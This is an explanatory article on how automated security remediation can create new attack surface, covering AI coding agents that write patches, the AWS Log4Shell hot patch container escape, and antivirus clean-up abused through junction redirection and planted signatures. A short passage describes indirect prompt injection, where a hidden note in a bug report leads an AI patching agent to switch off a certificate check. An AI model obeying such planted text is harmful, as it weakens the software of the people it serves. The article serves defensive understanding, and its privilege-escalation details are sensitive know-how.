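# When automated security remediation creates new attack surface

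## What remediation agents do and how a fix can add attack surface

Automated security remediation is the use of software to correct security weaknesses with little or no human review of each correction. A remediation agent is software, with or without a language model, that responds to a security finding by changing code, configuration, files, accounts or network rules. Examples include an antivirus program that quarantines a suspect file and a coding agent that rewrites a vulnerable function. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can supply input to it or make it act. A good fix reduces the attack surface, but some fixes increase it because the change contains a flaw of its own or because the agent gives attackers a new target.

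### From finding to closed ticket

Suppose a scanner examines the code of an online shop and reports that text from the search box flows straight into a database query. A visitor could type database commands into the box and read other customers' orders, a flaw known as SQL injection. A remediation agent would take the finding through six steps:

1. Detect. The scanner raises an alert, which becomes a ticket.
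2. Diagnose. The agent traces where the text enters, which functions handle it and which other pages share the same query code.
3. Choose an action. It could rewrite the query so that the database treats the text purely as data, block suspicious searches at the firewall, or upgrade a faulty library.
4. Apply. The change goes into a copy of the code or straight into the live system.
5. Verify. The agent reruns the scanner and the shop's tests, and returns to an earlier step if either fails.
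6. Close. The ticket closes and the flaw drops off the security team's list.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle in systems that patch code with language models. Static analysis, which examines code for known weakness patterns without running it, narrows down the suspect functions. The model writes a candidate patch, the system applies and tests it in a sandbox, and the logs of a failed attempt go into the next prompt. Their account shows two weaknesses in this process. A diagnosis that starts from the functions named in a crash report can miss a cause in shared data elsewhere. The final test is also narrow. In the tasks they took from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a patch counted as correct if it stopped one known input from crashing the program and the project's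 functional tests passed.

The code-hosting company GitHub sells one such product, Agentic Autofix, which entered public preview in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), the process starts when someone assigns an alert to Copilot, the company's coding agent. Copilot reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine. If the alert persists, Copilot revises the fix. It then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that developers can inspect, amend and merge into the main code. Writing the fix typically takes two to four minutes. A script can also assign alerts through GitHub's programming interface, so it is possible that nobody looks at the alert or the fix until the merge. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) explains that in September the company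 extended the process to code-quality findings, with up to 25 in one batch, and that this also ends in a pull request. The product manual, GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, describes the product as best effort only, partly because the rerun cannot confirm fixes for alerts that come from a customer's own queries.

GitLab (2026), a competing host, describes a similar arrangement in which its Duo agent writes a fix and runs it through the project's usual tests and scans, and developers then review the change alongside the results. Both vendors therefore have a person review code fixes before they are merged. Other kinds of action more often follow a rule that someone set in advance, though the settings vary widely between products and customers.

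| Action | What changes | Usual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Source code in a repository | A developer reviews and merges a pull request |
| Dependency upgrade | The version of a third-party package that a project uses | A developer, or a rule that merges upgrades once the tests pass |
| Configuration change | A cloud setting, or the infrastructure-as-code file from which tools build the cloud resources | An administrator, or a policy that permits automatic correction |
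| Hot patch | The code of a running program, until a corrected version arrives | The operator who installs the patching tool; the tool then acts on every matching program |
| File quarantine | The location and accessibility of a suspect file | The antivirus policy, in advance |
| Account or network block | Who can log in, or which addresses can connect | A response rule in advance, or an analyst who confirms each block |

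The difference exists because a quarantine loses most of its value if it has to wait until Monday for approval, while a code patch has to go through testing and release anyway. As a result, the actions with the most immediate effect on a live system tend to get the least individual review.

Review of code patches is limited by the reviewers' time. In Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch*, Marcelo Oliveira, GitHub's vice president of product management, said that GitHub is responsible for the quality of suggested fixes and the customer is responsible for the decision to merge. He also warned customers against just turning a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. That division of responsibility only works if the customer's developers have time to read what they merge.

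### Three routes to new attack surface

The agent's own privileges are one source of attack surface. To delete malware or rewrite a firewall rule, a program needs more power over the system than most users have, and an attacker who cannot get that power directly may be able to trick the program into using it for them. Security engineers call a program tricked this way a confused deputy. For example, an attacker with an ordinary account replaces a suspect file with a link to a system file, and the antivirus program, which runs with full rights, deletes the system file. GitLab limits the exposure of its own agent by restricting it to permissions that both it and the requesting user have, but this protects less when the user is an administrator.

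The content of a fix can also add attack surface. This is the most familiar route, since a patch is new code and new code has bugs. For example, an agent might add a decoder to check uploaded images, and a memory error in the decoder might then let an attacker take over the server with a crafted image. Xu and colleagues list new parsing paths, and new places where untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, as one way an automated patch can fail. A configuration change can add attack surface without any new code, for instance by opening a closed port.

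Attackers can also supply the input the agent acts on. Remediation agents read bug reports, log lines and package descriptions, and outsiders write much of this material. If an agent follows fixed rules, an outsider only has to produce the pattern that triggers a rule. For example, anyone can get a colleague locked out by typing enough wrong passwords into the colleague's account. An agent that uses a language model is also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data the model reads and the model treats it as instructions. A stranger might file a bug report with a hidden note telling the agent to switch off a certificate check, and the agent's patch would switch it off.

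These routes combine, and the damage depends a lot on how they do. A planted instruction that produces a draft pull request still has to get past a reviewer, but the same instruction takes effect immediately if it reaches an agent that controls live firewall rules.

### Four ways for a fix to go wrong

People often file every bad fix under "the patch broke something", which merges four outcomes with different consequences.

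An incomplete fix blocks the known attack but leaves the flaw reachable by another route. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Developers repaired CVE-2016-7097 (CVE numbers identify individual flaws in a public catalogue) in several of the kernel's file systems. They understood the flaw but overlooked one affected file system, tmpfs, so the same weakness came back under a second number, CVE-2017-5551.

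A new vulnerability is a flaw that the fix itself created. In repairing CVE-2017-5986, a kernel developer wrongly removed an assertion, a check that halts the program when something supposedly impossible happens. The removal led to a double free, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Attackers can sometimes use this error to take control of the machine. This is a security regression, meaning that a security property held before the fix and fails after it. An incomplete fix is not a regression, because the property never held. Testers can look for a regression by comparing the system before and after the change, but this comparison will not reveal an incomplete fix.

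Changed behaviour means that the flaw is gone but the program no longer does everything it should, typically because the patch rejects valid input along with malicious input. In the online shop, a patch that strips apostrophes from every search would stop some injection attacks, but it would also stop customers named O'Brien from finding their orders. In an outage, the service stops altogether. Neither necessarily helps an attacker, but an outage becomes attack surface once an outsider can make the agent cause one on demand. Both can also do harm over time, because a buggy security update can erode users' trust in later ones, as Mozilla's *Fixing security holes without introducing new bugs* (2010) points out. Users who put off the next update stay exposed for longer to the vulnerabilities it fixes.

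Liu and colleagues use "incomplete" more broadly, for fixes that leave the flaw or add another. Of the 26 faulty kernel fixes they collected, 11 left part of the original flaw in place, and the other 15 repaired it wrongly or introduced a new one.

The least visible harm comes from an incomplete fix that changes no other behaviour. The system is technically no worse than before, but its owners are worse off. The open ticket kept the flaw in the queue, justified extra monitoring, and perhaps kept a temporary firewall rule in place, and all of that tends to stop when the ticket closes. If the patch is public, it also shows attackers where to look.

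Most of the faulty fixes in the kernel sample came to light after 50 to 200 days, but one lasted 1,564 days. The repair of CVE-2005-4881 initialised the wrong field, and the neighbouring field kept leaking data until 2009. An agent that closes tickets quickly on weak evidence could produce many such fixes, and the usual dashboard would record them as progress. Oliveira, in the interview with Help Net Security, advised against relying on mean time to remediate for roughly this reason. He would rather track how much high-risk exposure remains in the code, and count verified fixes separately from alerts that someone only suppressed or reclassified.

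### Bad fixes before AI

Faulty fixes predate language models, and a count of flaws in AI-written patches is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for human-written ones. The best-known human figure comes from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), which sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other.

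Those numbers cover bugs of all kinds, so they are not a rate of security failures. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 12% of security fixes were incomplete, in their broad sense of the term. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, by Gu, Barr and colleagues, reports that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three Java projects. That is a share of bugs, not of fixes, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures. Somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of human fixes in large, old codebases seem to have had something wrong with them, but how often the result was exploitable is much less certain.

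*An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) examined 72 Mozilla bug fixes that had introduced 78 vulnerabilities. Developers had discussed the possible security impact in only 5 of the 72 bug reports. In interviews, five of the developers involved said they had worried about the difficulty of the bug and the pressure to fix it, and had assumed that tools would catch any new vulnerability. Tools that observe a program as it runs helped find around 30% of the vulnerabilities, but users were the largest single source of discovery. The sample contains only fixes known to have caused vulnerabilities, so it cannot be used to estimate how often fixes introduce them.

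Some of these human causes carry over to agents. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files they were fixing. An agent often starts in a similar position, although it can read far more of the code in two minutes than a newcomer would. Like a developer under pressure to remove a bug, an agent working to clear an alert has a narrow goal that leaves out the rest of the system. Automation mainly increases the volume, since a mistake that one developer repeats a few times a year can appear in hundreds of pull requests in a week.

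### The case for speed

The argument for accepting some of this risk is that slow remediation is also dangerous, and recent figures suggest it is getting slower. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the US telecommunications company, reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, more than with any other method of entry. It also reports that in 2025 organisations fully remediated only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

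The cause seems to be workload more than negligence. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Verizon also tracked individual cases through more than a billion scanner records. In every year studied, 60% to 70% were still open a week after detection, despite years of investment in tools and process. After four weeks, 35% were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. If human teams have reached their limit, agents are one of the few ways to add capacity. Oliveira claims that GitHub has seen backlog fixes at four times the rate of human-only baselines, but this is a vendor's own figure, and it counts all completed fixes, whether or not they held up.

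Attackers are also speeding up. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability has fallen, and Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is shrinking the window for defence from months to hours. That may be right for new flaws, but much of the danger comes from older ones. Verizon found that 80% of the listed flaws that attackers exploit almost daily had entered the public catalogue before 2024, which gave defenders about two years to act.

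These figures support automating the installation of existing patches better than automating the writing of new code. They measure how long organisations take to patch publicly listed flaws, many of which have a tested vendor patch that nobody has installed. An agent that rolls out existing patches addresses that delay directly. An agent that writes new code for an organisation's own software handles different flaws, and the figures are little help in judging the risk of waiting another day for a reviewer. That risk is high for a flaw under active attack on an internet-facing server, but probably small for a three-year-old alert in an internal tool.

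## The AWS Log4Shell hot patch that let containers take over their hosts

In December 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a tool that patched running Java programs against a severe flaw known as Log4Shell. Avrahami (2022), in *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation*, showed that an attacker inside any container on a server could exploit a flaw in the tool to take over the whole server. Avrahami worked at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

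Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) was a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write their logs. Log4j treated certain text in a log message as a request to fetch something over the network. An attacker who got such text into a log, such as by typing it into a login form, could make the program download and run the attacker's code. The permanent fix was to upgrade Log4j, but a company had to find every program that contained it, then rebuild and restart each one.

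AWS's *Hotpatch for Apache Log4j* gives this delay as the reason for building the hot patch. The tool searched for every running Java program on a server and switched off the dangerous lookup in each without a restart.

### How the tool reached so many servers

AWS published the tool in several forms. It ran as a background service on ordinary Linux servers. For Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of servers called nodes, AWS supplied an installer (a DaemonSet) that put the same service on every node. A separate version, Hotdog, covered Bottlerocket, AWS's hardened Linux for running containers. Customers could also install the tool outside AWS's cloud, including in their own data centres.

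AWS's *Advice on mitigating the Apache log4j security issue* also includes a template that installs the tool on every virtual server in a customer's account, including servers added later. But on Fargate, where AWS manages the servers itself, customers had to request the hot patch, partly so that they could test it outside production first.

From 17 December, installing Java on Amazon Linux also installed the service. According to AWS's *ALAS2CORRETTO8-2021-001* (2021), an advisory for one of the Java packages, Amazon's versions of Java did not contain the Log4Shell flaw, but a customer might load a vulnerable copy of Log4j into them. The service was therefore installed even on servers that had nothing for it to repair. Avrahami published no count of exposed servers, but this default probably put the service on more of them than customers did by choosing to install it.

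### What normally confines a container

A container is an application packaged with the files it needs. Many containers can run side by side on one server, the host, and they all share the host's kernel. Operators often rely on containers to keep applications apart, so that a break-in at one does not spread to its neighbours. Linux enforces the separation with several limits:

- Namespaces restrict what the container can see, such as files, processes and network connections.
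- Capabilities divide the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account, into separate permissions, of which a container normally gets only a few.
- Seccomp filters block requests to the kernel that the container has no need to make.
- Control groups, or cgroups, restrict its use of resources such as memory and processor time.

Operators can also run the container's programs as an ordinary user instead of root, or add a user namespace, which maps root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host. A process that gets past these limits and controls the host has escaped the container. Avrahami warns that a single escape is sometimes enough to take over every node in a Kubernetes cluster.

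### How the service ran its target's code

The hot patch service itself ran on the host as root. When it dealt with a container, it went through these steps:

1. It searched for processes running a program file named "java". Any such process counted as a candidate, inside or outside a container.
2. It located the program file, which for a containerised process lay inside the container.
3. It ran that file to find out which version of Java it was.
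4. It ran the file again to inject the fix.

In steps 3 and 4, the service entered all the container's namespaces except the user namespace, then ran the container's file as root, with all capabilities and without seccomp or cgroups. A genuine copy of Java would harmlessly report its version, but a file written by an attacker had enough privileges to break out of the container and control the host.

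The service did not check that the file was Java, so containers with no Java application could exploit it too. For example, an attacker who had broken into a container running a Python website only had to create a program named "java" and start it. Neither running the container as an ordinary user nor using a user namespace prevented the attack, because the service ran the file as root and outside the namespace. Even without containers, someone with an ordinary account on the host could become root by planting a fake "java" there.

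A security researcher who publishes as justinsteven later compared versions of the service's script. The 15 December version looked up and logged which user each Java process was running as. It then ran the program file as root, at least for the version check, even though it already had the information it needed to drop its extra privileges.

An attacker first needed access to a container or an ordinary account on the host. Alternatively, the attacker could get a user to run a malicious container image, the template from which a container starts. Avrahami demonstrated the malicious image on a Kubernetes cluster with the hot patch installed. As soon as a user ran it, the container escaped and gave a remote machine root access to the host. He described no attacks by criminals.

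### Four months to a complete fix

AWS released the package with container support on 14 December 2021. Unit 42 found the flaw on 20 December and reported it the next day, and AWS published fixes on 23 December. On 27 December, Unit 42 told AWS that attackers could bypass these fixes. AWS released the final fixes on 19 April 2022, and Unit 42 made the flaws public the same day.

| CVE | Affected tool | Flaw | Fix released |
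|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-3100 | Hot patch service | Ran the target's program with excessive privileges | 23 December 2021, incomplete |
| CVE-2021-3101 | Hotdog | The same | 23 December 2021, incomplete |
| CVE-2022-0070 | Hot patch service | Incomplete fix of CVE-2021-3100 | 19 April 2022 |
| CVE-2022-0071 | Hotdog | Incomplete fix of CVE-2021-3101 | 19 April 2022 |
| CVE-2022-33915 | Hot patch service | Race condition in the April fix | June 2022 |
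| CVE-2026-85656 | Hot patch service | Mishandled line breaks in a program's path | July 2026 |

MITRE's official record of the first flaw, *Log4j hot patch package privilege escalation* (2022), gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges. The package's change log, which justinsteven reproduces, shows how much the December fix had left undone. The developers did not make the service copy the target's capabilities, seccomp filters and cgroups until 14 February. On 31 March they made everything the service ran inside a container run as the target's own user. Unit 42 reviewed the result and raised a few remaining issues on 4 April, and a change logged three days later was meant to stop the service from trusting input that users control.

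Unit 42 found the gaps in the first fix in four days, and AWS took another 113 days to close them. During that time, customers who had installed the December update were still exposed, and the gaps were not publicly disclosed until April.

Even the April release did not fully fix the problem on every system. AWS's *ALAS2-2022-1773* (2022) explains that copying capabilities required a newer kernel on Amazon Linux 1 and on some servers with ARM processors. Users of the Kubernetes installer on Debian and Ubuntu had to wait until early May for a fixed version.

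### Later flaws in the same package

The April fix contained another vulnerability, a race condition. The service now ran each program as the user who owned the process, but it read the program's location first and the user's identity a moment later. An attacker could change the process between the two readings, so that the service read root's identity and ran the attacker's file as root. In justinsteven's tests, an attacker with an ordinary account could do this in between 15 seconds and 4 minutes. AWS fixed the vulnerability in June 2022, essentially by reversing the order of the two readings.

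Four years later, AWS's *CVE-2026-85656* (2026) described another flaw, which might let a local user run commands as root through a Java process whose file path contains a line break. The April 2022 script already skipped paths with special characters, so the developers had seen the general danger, but their check seems to have missed line breaks. AWS's *ALAS2-2026-3784* (2026) dates the corrected package to 8 July 2026, more than four and a half years after the Log4Shell emergency.

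### Why a temporary fix stayed in place

AWS told customers from the start that the hot patch was a short-term measure and that they still had to upgrade Log4j. It also advised against applying the patch to containers that already had a safe version. However, several things kept the service running after it was no longer needed.

The simplest reason the hot patch stayed installed is that, as Avrahami notes, there was no strong incentive to remove it. A customer who had upgraded Log4j might keep it as a second layer of defence. It caused no visible trouble, and removing a security tool can look riskier than leaving it alone.

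Removal was also easy to get wrong. An administrator who deleted the Kubernetes installer could reasonably think the hot patch was gone, but the service it had installed stayed on every node. In mid-2022, when justinsteven checked, Amazon Linux's Java packages were still installing the service automatically, so new servers kept getting it even though many had never been vulnerable to Log4Shell.

AWS retired the hot patch mainly by leaving it out of newer products. Fargate stopped supporting it on 27 October 2023. AWS's *Removal of log4j hotpatch (log4j-cve-2021-44228-hotpatch)* explains that Amazon Linux 2023, the successor to Amazon Linux 2, does not include it because it was meant to give customers time to patch and 15 months had passed. Amazon Linux 2 kept the package, so AWS was still repairing it in 2026. An expiry date set at installation would have forced someone to decide whether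 each server still needed the patch.

### Whether the hot patch was worth the risk

Avrahami credited the hot patch with stopping "countless attacks", though he gave no figure, and did not conclude that customers should have refused it. He told anyone still exposed to Log4Shell to deal with that first. That priority makes sense because Log4Shell let strangers on the internet run code on a server, and attackers were actively using it, while the hot patch's flaws only helped someone who already had a foothold. The hot patch was worth the risk on a server whose owner could not upgrade its vulnerable Log4j that week.

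On a server that did not use Log4j, or whose owner had already upgraded it, the service prevented nothing and still gave attackers a way to gain root access. Avrahami thought the danger was greatest where several customers shared a cluster, or where people ran container images from sources they did not trust. Automatic installation put the service on servers whether or not they needed it. AWS could have kept most of the benefit and exposed fewer servers by installing the service only where a scan had found a vulnerable copy of Log4j, although a scan would have missed some copies.

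### Testing a fixer against a hostile target

The service was a script that followed fixed rules, with no language model involved. It became a confused deputy because it had more privileges than its target and ran a file that the target controlled. Any remediation agent that meets those two conditions is open to the same attack. A coding agent meets them if it runs a project's tests on a machine that holds passwords the project's contributors shouldn't have. Antivirus products have had a closely related weakness.

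Ordinary testing would not have exposed the flaw. A customer who tried the hot patch on a copy of their application would have learned whether the application still worked, and the trial would have passed because a genuine Java program does nothing harmful with extra privileges.

Testers can expose this flaw by running the fixer against a target built to misbehave. A tester could put a small program named "java" in a container and have it record the user, capabilities, seccomp filters and cgroups it runs with. The tester then starts the hot patch service and compares the record with the container's normal limits. The hot patch fails the test if the program ran with any extra privilege. This test would have caught the original flaw before release, and rerunning it in December should have shown that the first fix was incomplete.

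The same test would have missed the later flaws unless the tester varied the target further. The tester would have needed a process that changes identity while the service examines it to catch the race condition, and a file path with strange characters to catch the 2026 flaw. A tester is unlikely to think of every variation, so the fixer is safer if it avoids handling hostile code itself where it can. Avrahami advises developers to leave operations on a container's processes and files to an established container runtime, the software that normally starts and confines containers. Runtimes have had flaws too, but many more people have examined them than had examined a script written over a weekend.

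## Antivirus clean-up turned against the machine it protects

Antivirus software is probably the most widespread remediation agent. Microsoft Defender runs on every supported version of Windows. Like the AWS hot patch, antivirus products run with high privileges when they handle attackers' files, and researchers have shown how to use those privileges to delete system files, erase databases and take full control of Windows computers.

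### What happens after a detection

Endpoint security software runs on individual computers, or endpoints. It includes antivirus programs and endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which also record activity on each machine so that analysts can investigate. Some products check a file when a program opens it, others when a program finishes writing it, and most can also scan on request. When a product detects malware, it can do several things with the file:

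- Delete it.
- Quarantine it, by moving it to a protected folder where it cannot run but an administrator can still recover it.
- Restore it to its original place, for example after a false alarm.

Defender runs its clean-up as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with nearly unlimited rights. It needs these rights because malware can be anywhere, including in administrator or Windows folders. Roque (2026) explains in *RedSun* that Defender also takes a snapshot of the disk during clean-up so that it can undo its changes. Windows also gives antivirus products access that it denies to other programs. SafeBreach (2022), a security company, found that a Windows feature that protects chosen folders from ransomware did not stop antivirus software from deleting files in them.

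An ordinary user has none of these rights but can start a clean-up by saving a malicious file, which the product will then try to delete. To do damage, the user only needs a way to make the product delete something else.

### Redirecting a deletion

In 2022, Or Yair, a researcher at SafeBreach, found a way to make antivirus products delete the wrong file. He named it Aikido, after the martial art that turns an opponent's strength against them. The products he attacked detected a malicious file, recorded its path (the list of folders that leads to it), and later deleted whatever they found there. If someone changed one of the folders in the meantime, the same path could lead to a different file.

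Windows lets users make this change with a junction, a folder that automatically redirects to another folder. Symbolic links do much the same thing, but by default only administrators can create them, because attackers have abused them so often. Any user can create a junction inside their own folders. An employee could therefore save a malicious file in one of their own folders, then replace that folder with a junction to a system folder that contains a file of the same name. Programmers call this flaw "time of check to time of use", because the program checks one thing and then acts on another.

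Yair's first attempts failed because the gap between detection and deletion was too short. Some products blocked all changes to the file as soon as he created it. Others detected that the file was gone and cancelled the deletion. He then lengthened the gap by keeping the malicious file open in another program. The product could not delete the file while it was in use, so it prompted for a restart and postponed the deletion until then, which left plenty of time to rearrange the folders. After the restart, some products left the deletion to Windows and others did it themselves, but in the vulnerable ones nothing checked whether the path still led to the original file.

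Yair tested 11 products and found six vulnerable. Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers, Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers* lists the six, which came from four vendors.

| Vendor | Affected products | CVE | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defender, Defender for Endpoint | CVE-2022-37971 | Malware Protection Engine 1.1.19700.2 |
| Trend Micro | Apex One | CVE-2022-45797 | Hotfix 23573 and Patch b11136 |
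| Gen | Avast Antivirus, AVG Antivirus | CVE-2022-4173 | 22.10 |
| SentinelOne | SentinelOne's EDR agent | None by December 2022 | Not announced by December 2022 |

SafeBreach tested only products it had access to, so the results don't establish what share of the market was vulnerable. The attack was also slightly weaker against Microsoft's products, where Yair could delete whole folders but not individually chosen files. That made little difference to an attacker who wanted to cause damage. His demonstration tool could delete the drivers that Windows needs to start, empty an administrator's folders, and delete the quarantine folder. It then filled the disk with random data so that nobody could recover the files. The attacker needed only an ordinary account on the machine and a restart.

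SafeBreach's description of the tool as "fully undetectable" seems overstated. SafeBreach reasoned that the trusted security product did the deleting, but the tool triggered each deletion with an EICAR file, a harmless test file that antivirus products detect by agreement. A detection normally leaves an alert that an analyst can investigate.

SafeBreach reported the flaws in July and August 2022 and published them on 7 December. Microsoft planned to disclose its fix on 11 October, and Gen released its own on 20 October, according to the vendors' replies in the slides for Yair's talk, *Aikido* (2022). The slides still listed SentinelOne's fixed version as "TBD".

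### Deleting a database with a planted signature

Aikido requires an account on the target machine. Tomer Bar and Shmuel Cohen, also of SafeBreach, looked for a way to trigger deletions from outside. They first presented the results at Black Hat USA in 2023 and returned to the subject at Black Hat Asia in April 2024 with *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024).

Their method exploits byte signatures, short sequences of bytes that identify known malware. Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024) explains that Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's EDR product both rely on them. If an attacker can insert such a sequence into an ordinary file, the product may treat it as malware and delete it. The attacker doesn't need to change any path, because the product deletes the same file it detected.

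Suppose the online shop from the earlier example keeps its customer records in one large database file. A visitor opens an account and enters a name that contains the signature of an old virus. The shop saves the name to the file, and when the antivirus product scans the file and finds the signature, it removes the whole file, including every customer's records. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* describes one attack on a database and another in which the attacker puts the signature in a comment on a video.

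SafeBreach found ten ways to deliver a signature and emphasised that an attacker did not have to log in. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* cautions that the attacker first needs access to the file or database. Both can be right, since a public sign-up form lets anyone write to a shop's database. The risk is much smaller for an internal database that takes no text from outsiders.

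Nobody has measured how many real databases the attack would destroy. TechRadar reports that Bar and Cohen did not try it on live systems because they feared doing irreversible damage. The attack would probably fail against many databases, because encryption or compression can change the bytes before they reach the disk, and administrators often exclude busy database files from scanning to save time. It also depends on the product removing files automatically instead of just raising an alert.

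### Why a fix was hard to find

Bar and Cohen bypassed Microsoft's first fix, for CVE-2023-24860, and the bypass received the identifier CVE-2023-36010. At Black Hat Asia they also presented a bypass of the second fix. According to TechRadar, Microsoft accepted the findings to some extent but eventually decided not to pursue them further.

The difficulty comes from how byte signatures work. Thinkst's *EDR = Erase Data Remotely, By Cooking An Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (2023), a summary of the first talk, notes that vendors usually treat signatures as the most reliable layer of detection, with the fewest false alarms. That is a good reason to let a product act on a match without waiting for a person. But false alarms are rare because ordinary files seldom contain a malware signature by accident, and that doesn't stop someone from inserting one on purpose.

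Any rule that makes a planted signature harmless risks letting some real malware go undetected. If a vendor told the product to ignore signatures inside database files, attackers could hide real malware in files that look like databases. Longer signatures would miss more variants of the same malware, and they would not help much against planting, because an attacker can copy a long sequence almost as easily as a short one.

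Changing what happens after the match is easier. A product can delete a small program that someone downloaded a minute ago, but only raise an alert when it finds a signature in a large database that has been in use for years. Quarantine is a weaker compromise because it preserves the data but still takes the shop offline until someone restores the file. An alert keeps the shop running but leaves any real malware in place until an analyst responds, which is probably acceptable for a file that no program executes.

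### RedSun and the file that came back

In April 2026, an anonymous researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published several attacks on Defender after a dispute with Microsoft over how it handles reports of flaws. One of them, RedSun, let an ordinary user gain SYSTEM rights by misdirecting Defender's clean-up. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, confirmed that it worked, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026).

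The flaw involved cloud files, which services such as OneDrive can show in a folder while their contents stay on a remote server. Windows marks these files with a tag. Roque found that when Defender encountered a tagged file during clean-up, it wrote the file back to its original location instead of removing it. He suggests that Microsoft may have meant to preserve files that belong to a cloud service. HotHardware's *Rejected By Microsoft, 3 Defender Zero-Days Are Now Actively Exploited* quotes the researcher's own account, which describes the same behaviour.

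Writing the file back was more dangerous because Defender did not check where the path led. After the detection, an attacker could replace the original folder with a junction to a Windows system folder, and Defender would then write into that folder with SYSTEM rights. Yair had exploited the same basic mistake in 2022 with Aikido, which could only destroy files, whereas RedSun let an attacker place a program where Windows would run it as SYSTEM.

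Huntress, a security company, explains that RedSun paused Defender in the middle of the clean-up while the attacker changed the folders. It used a Windows feature that lets one program make another wait before opening a file, so the attack did not depend on lucky timing. Vendors therefore cannot assume that a gap of a few milliseconds is too short to exploit.

Microsoft's advisory confirms part of this account. On 19 May, Microsoft (2026) described CVE-2026-41091 as a flaw in how Defender resolves links before it accesses a file, which can give an attacker SYSTEM rights. The advisory does not mention cloud files or the name RedSun. Roque and *About Elevation of Privilege* (2026), a note by a vulnerability analyst, both identify RedSun as CVE-2026-41091. MITRE's *Microsoft Defender Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) supports them, since it shows that the CVE number was reserved on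 16 April, the day RedSun appeared.

### BlueHammer and the snapshot

The same researcher had published BlueHammer about two weeks earlier. It also gave an ordinary user SYSTEM rights, but clean-up played a smaller part in it. According to Huntress's reconstruction, the attacker planted a harmless test string so that Defender would detect it and take a snapshot of the disk. The snapshot contained a copy of the Windows password database, which Windows normally keeps locked. The attacker then redirected a different operation, Defender's loading of a malware definition update, so that Defender read the password database instead and copied it where the attacker could open it.

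The clean-up therefore provided the copy of the passwords, and the update process delivered it. Microsoft (2026) classified the flaw, CVE-2026-33825, as insufficiently fine-grained access control in its advisory of 14 April and did not describe the mechanism.

### Use in attacks and the fixes

Huntress found both tools in a real intrusion. The intruder had entered an organisation's network, apparently with a stolen VPN password. Defender blocked and quarantined a copy of BlueHammer on 10 April. The intruder ran RedSun on 16 April, the day of its release. Neither tool appears to have worked. RedSun did not overwrite the system file, and BlueHammer did not extract any passwords.

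| | BlueHammer | RedSun |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-33825 | CVE-2026-41091, as analysts identify it |
| Exploit published | 2 or 3 April 2026 (accounts differ) | 16 April 2026 |
| Microsoft's advisory | 14 April 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| First fixed version | Antimalware Platform 4.18.26030.3011 | Malware Protection Engine 1.1.26040.8 |
| Exploited, according to Microsoft | No | Yes |

Microsoft's "No" for BlueHammer conflicts with a listing by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to NIST, the US standards agency, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 22 April. Microsoft revised its advisory on 30 April without changing the answer. Microsoft and CISA may apply different standards, but an administrator who read only Microsoft's advisory would have underestimated the urgency.

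RedSun was still unpatched on 20 April, when Huntress published its findings, so attackers had a working public exploit for at least four days and possibly up to 33. Most customers did not have to install anything when the fixes came, because Defender updates itself by default.

Maruccia reports in *Researchers warn Microsoft Defender vulnerability is already being exploited* that the researcher discovered RedSun while studying Microsoft's patch for another flaw, BlueHammer. Microsoft patched a later Defender flaw, RoguePlanet, in July, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* (2026). In September the researcher released ShieldCrash, an exploit that gives full SYSTEM rights on machines with that month's patches, according to Arghire's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026).

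### Checking the target at the moment of action

Automatic clean-up becomes dangerous when an attacker can choose what the product detects or where it acts. An attacker can control detection by planting a signature, much as they can use forged log entries to control which addresses a firewall blocks. Aikido and RedSun instead redirect the clean-up to a location the attacker chooses.

To protect the destination, a product has to verify its target at the moment it acts. It is safer to open the file once, confirm its contents and real location, and delete it through the same open handle, because changing the path then has no effect. Looking up the path again just before deletion is not enough, because an attacker may be able to pause the product after that lookup. If the product has to postpone the deletion until after a restart, it should identify the file again before it deletes anything.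 When it writes a file back to a user's folder, it can use that user's rights instead of its own, so that Windows blocks any write into a system folder.

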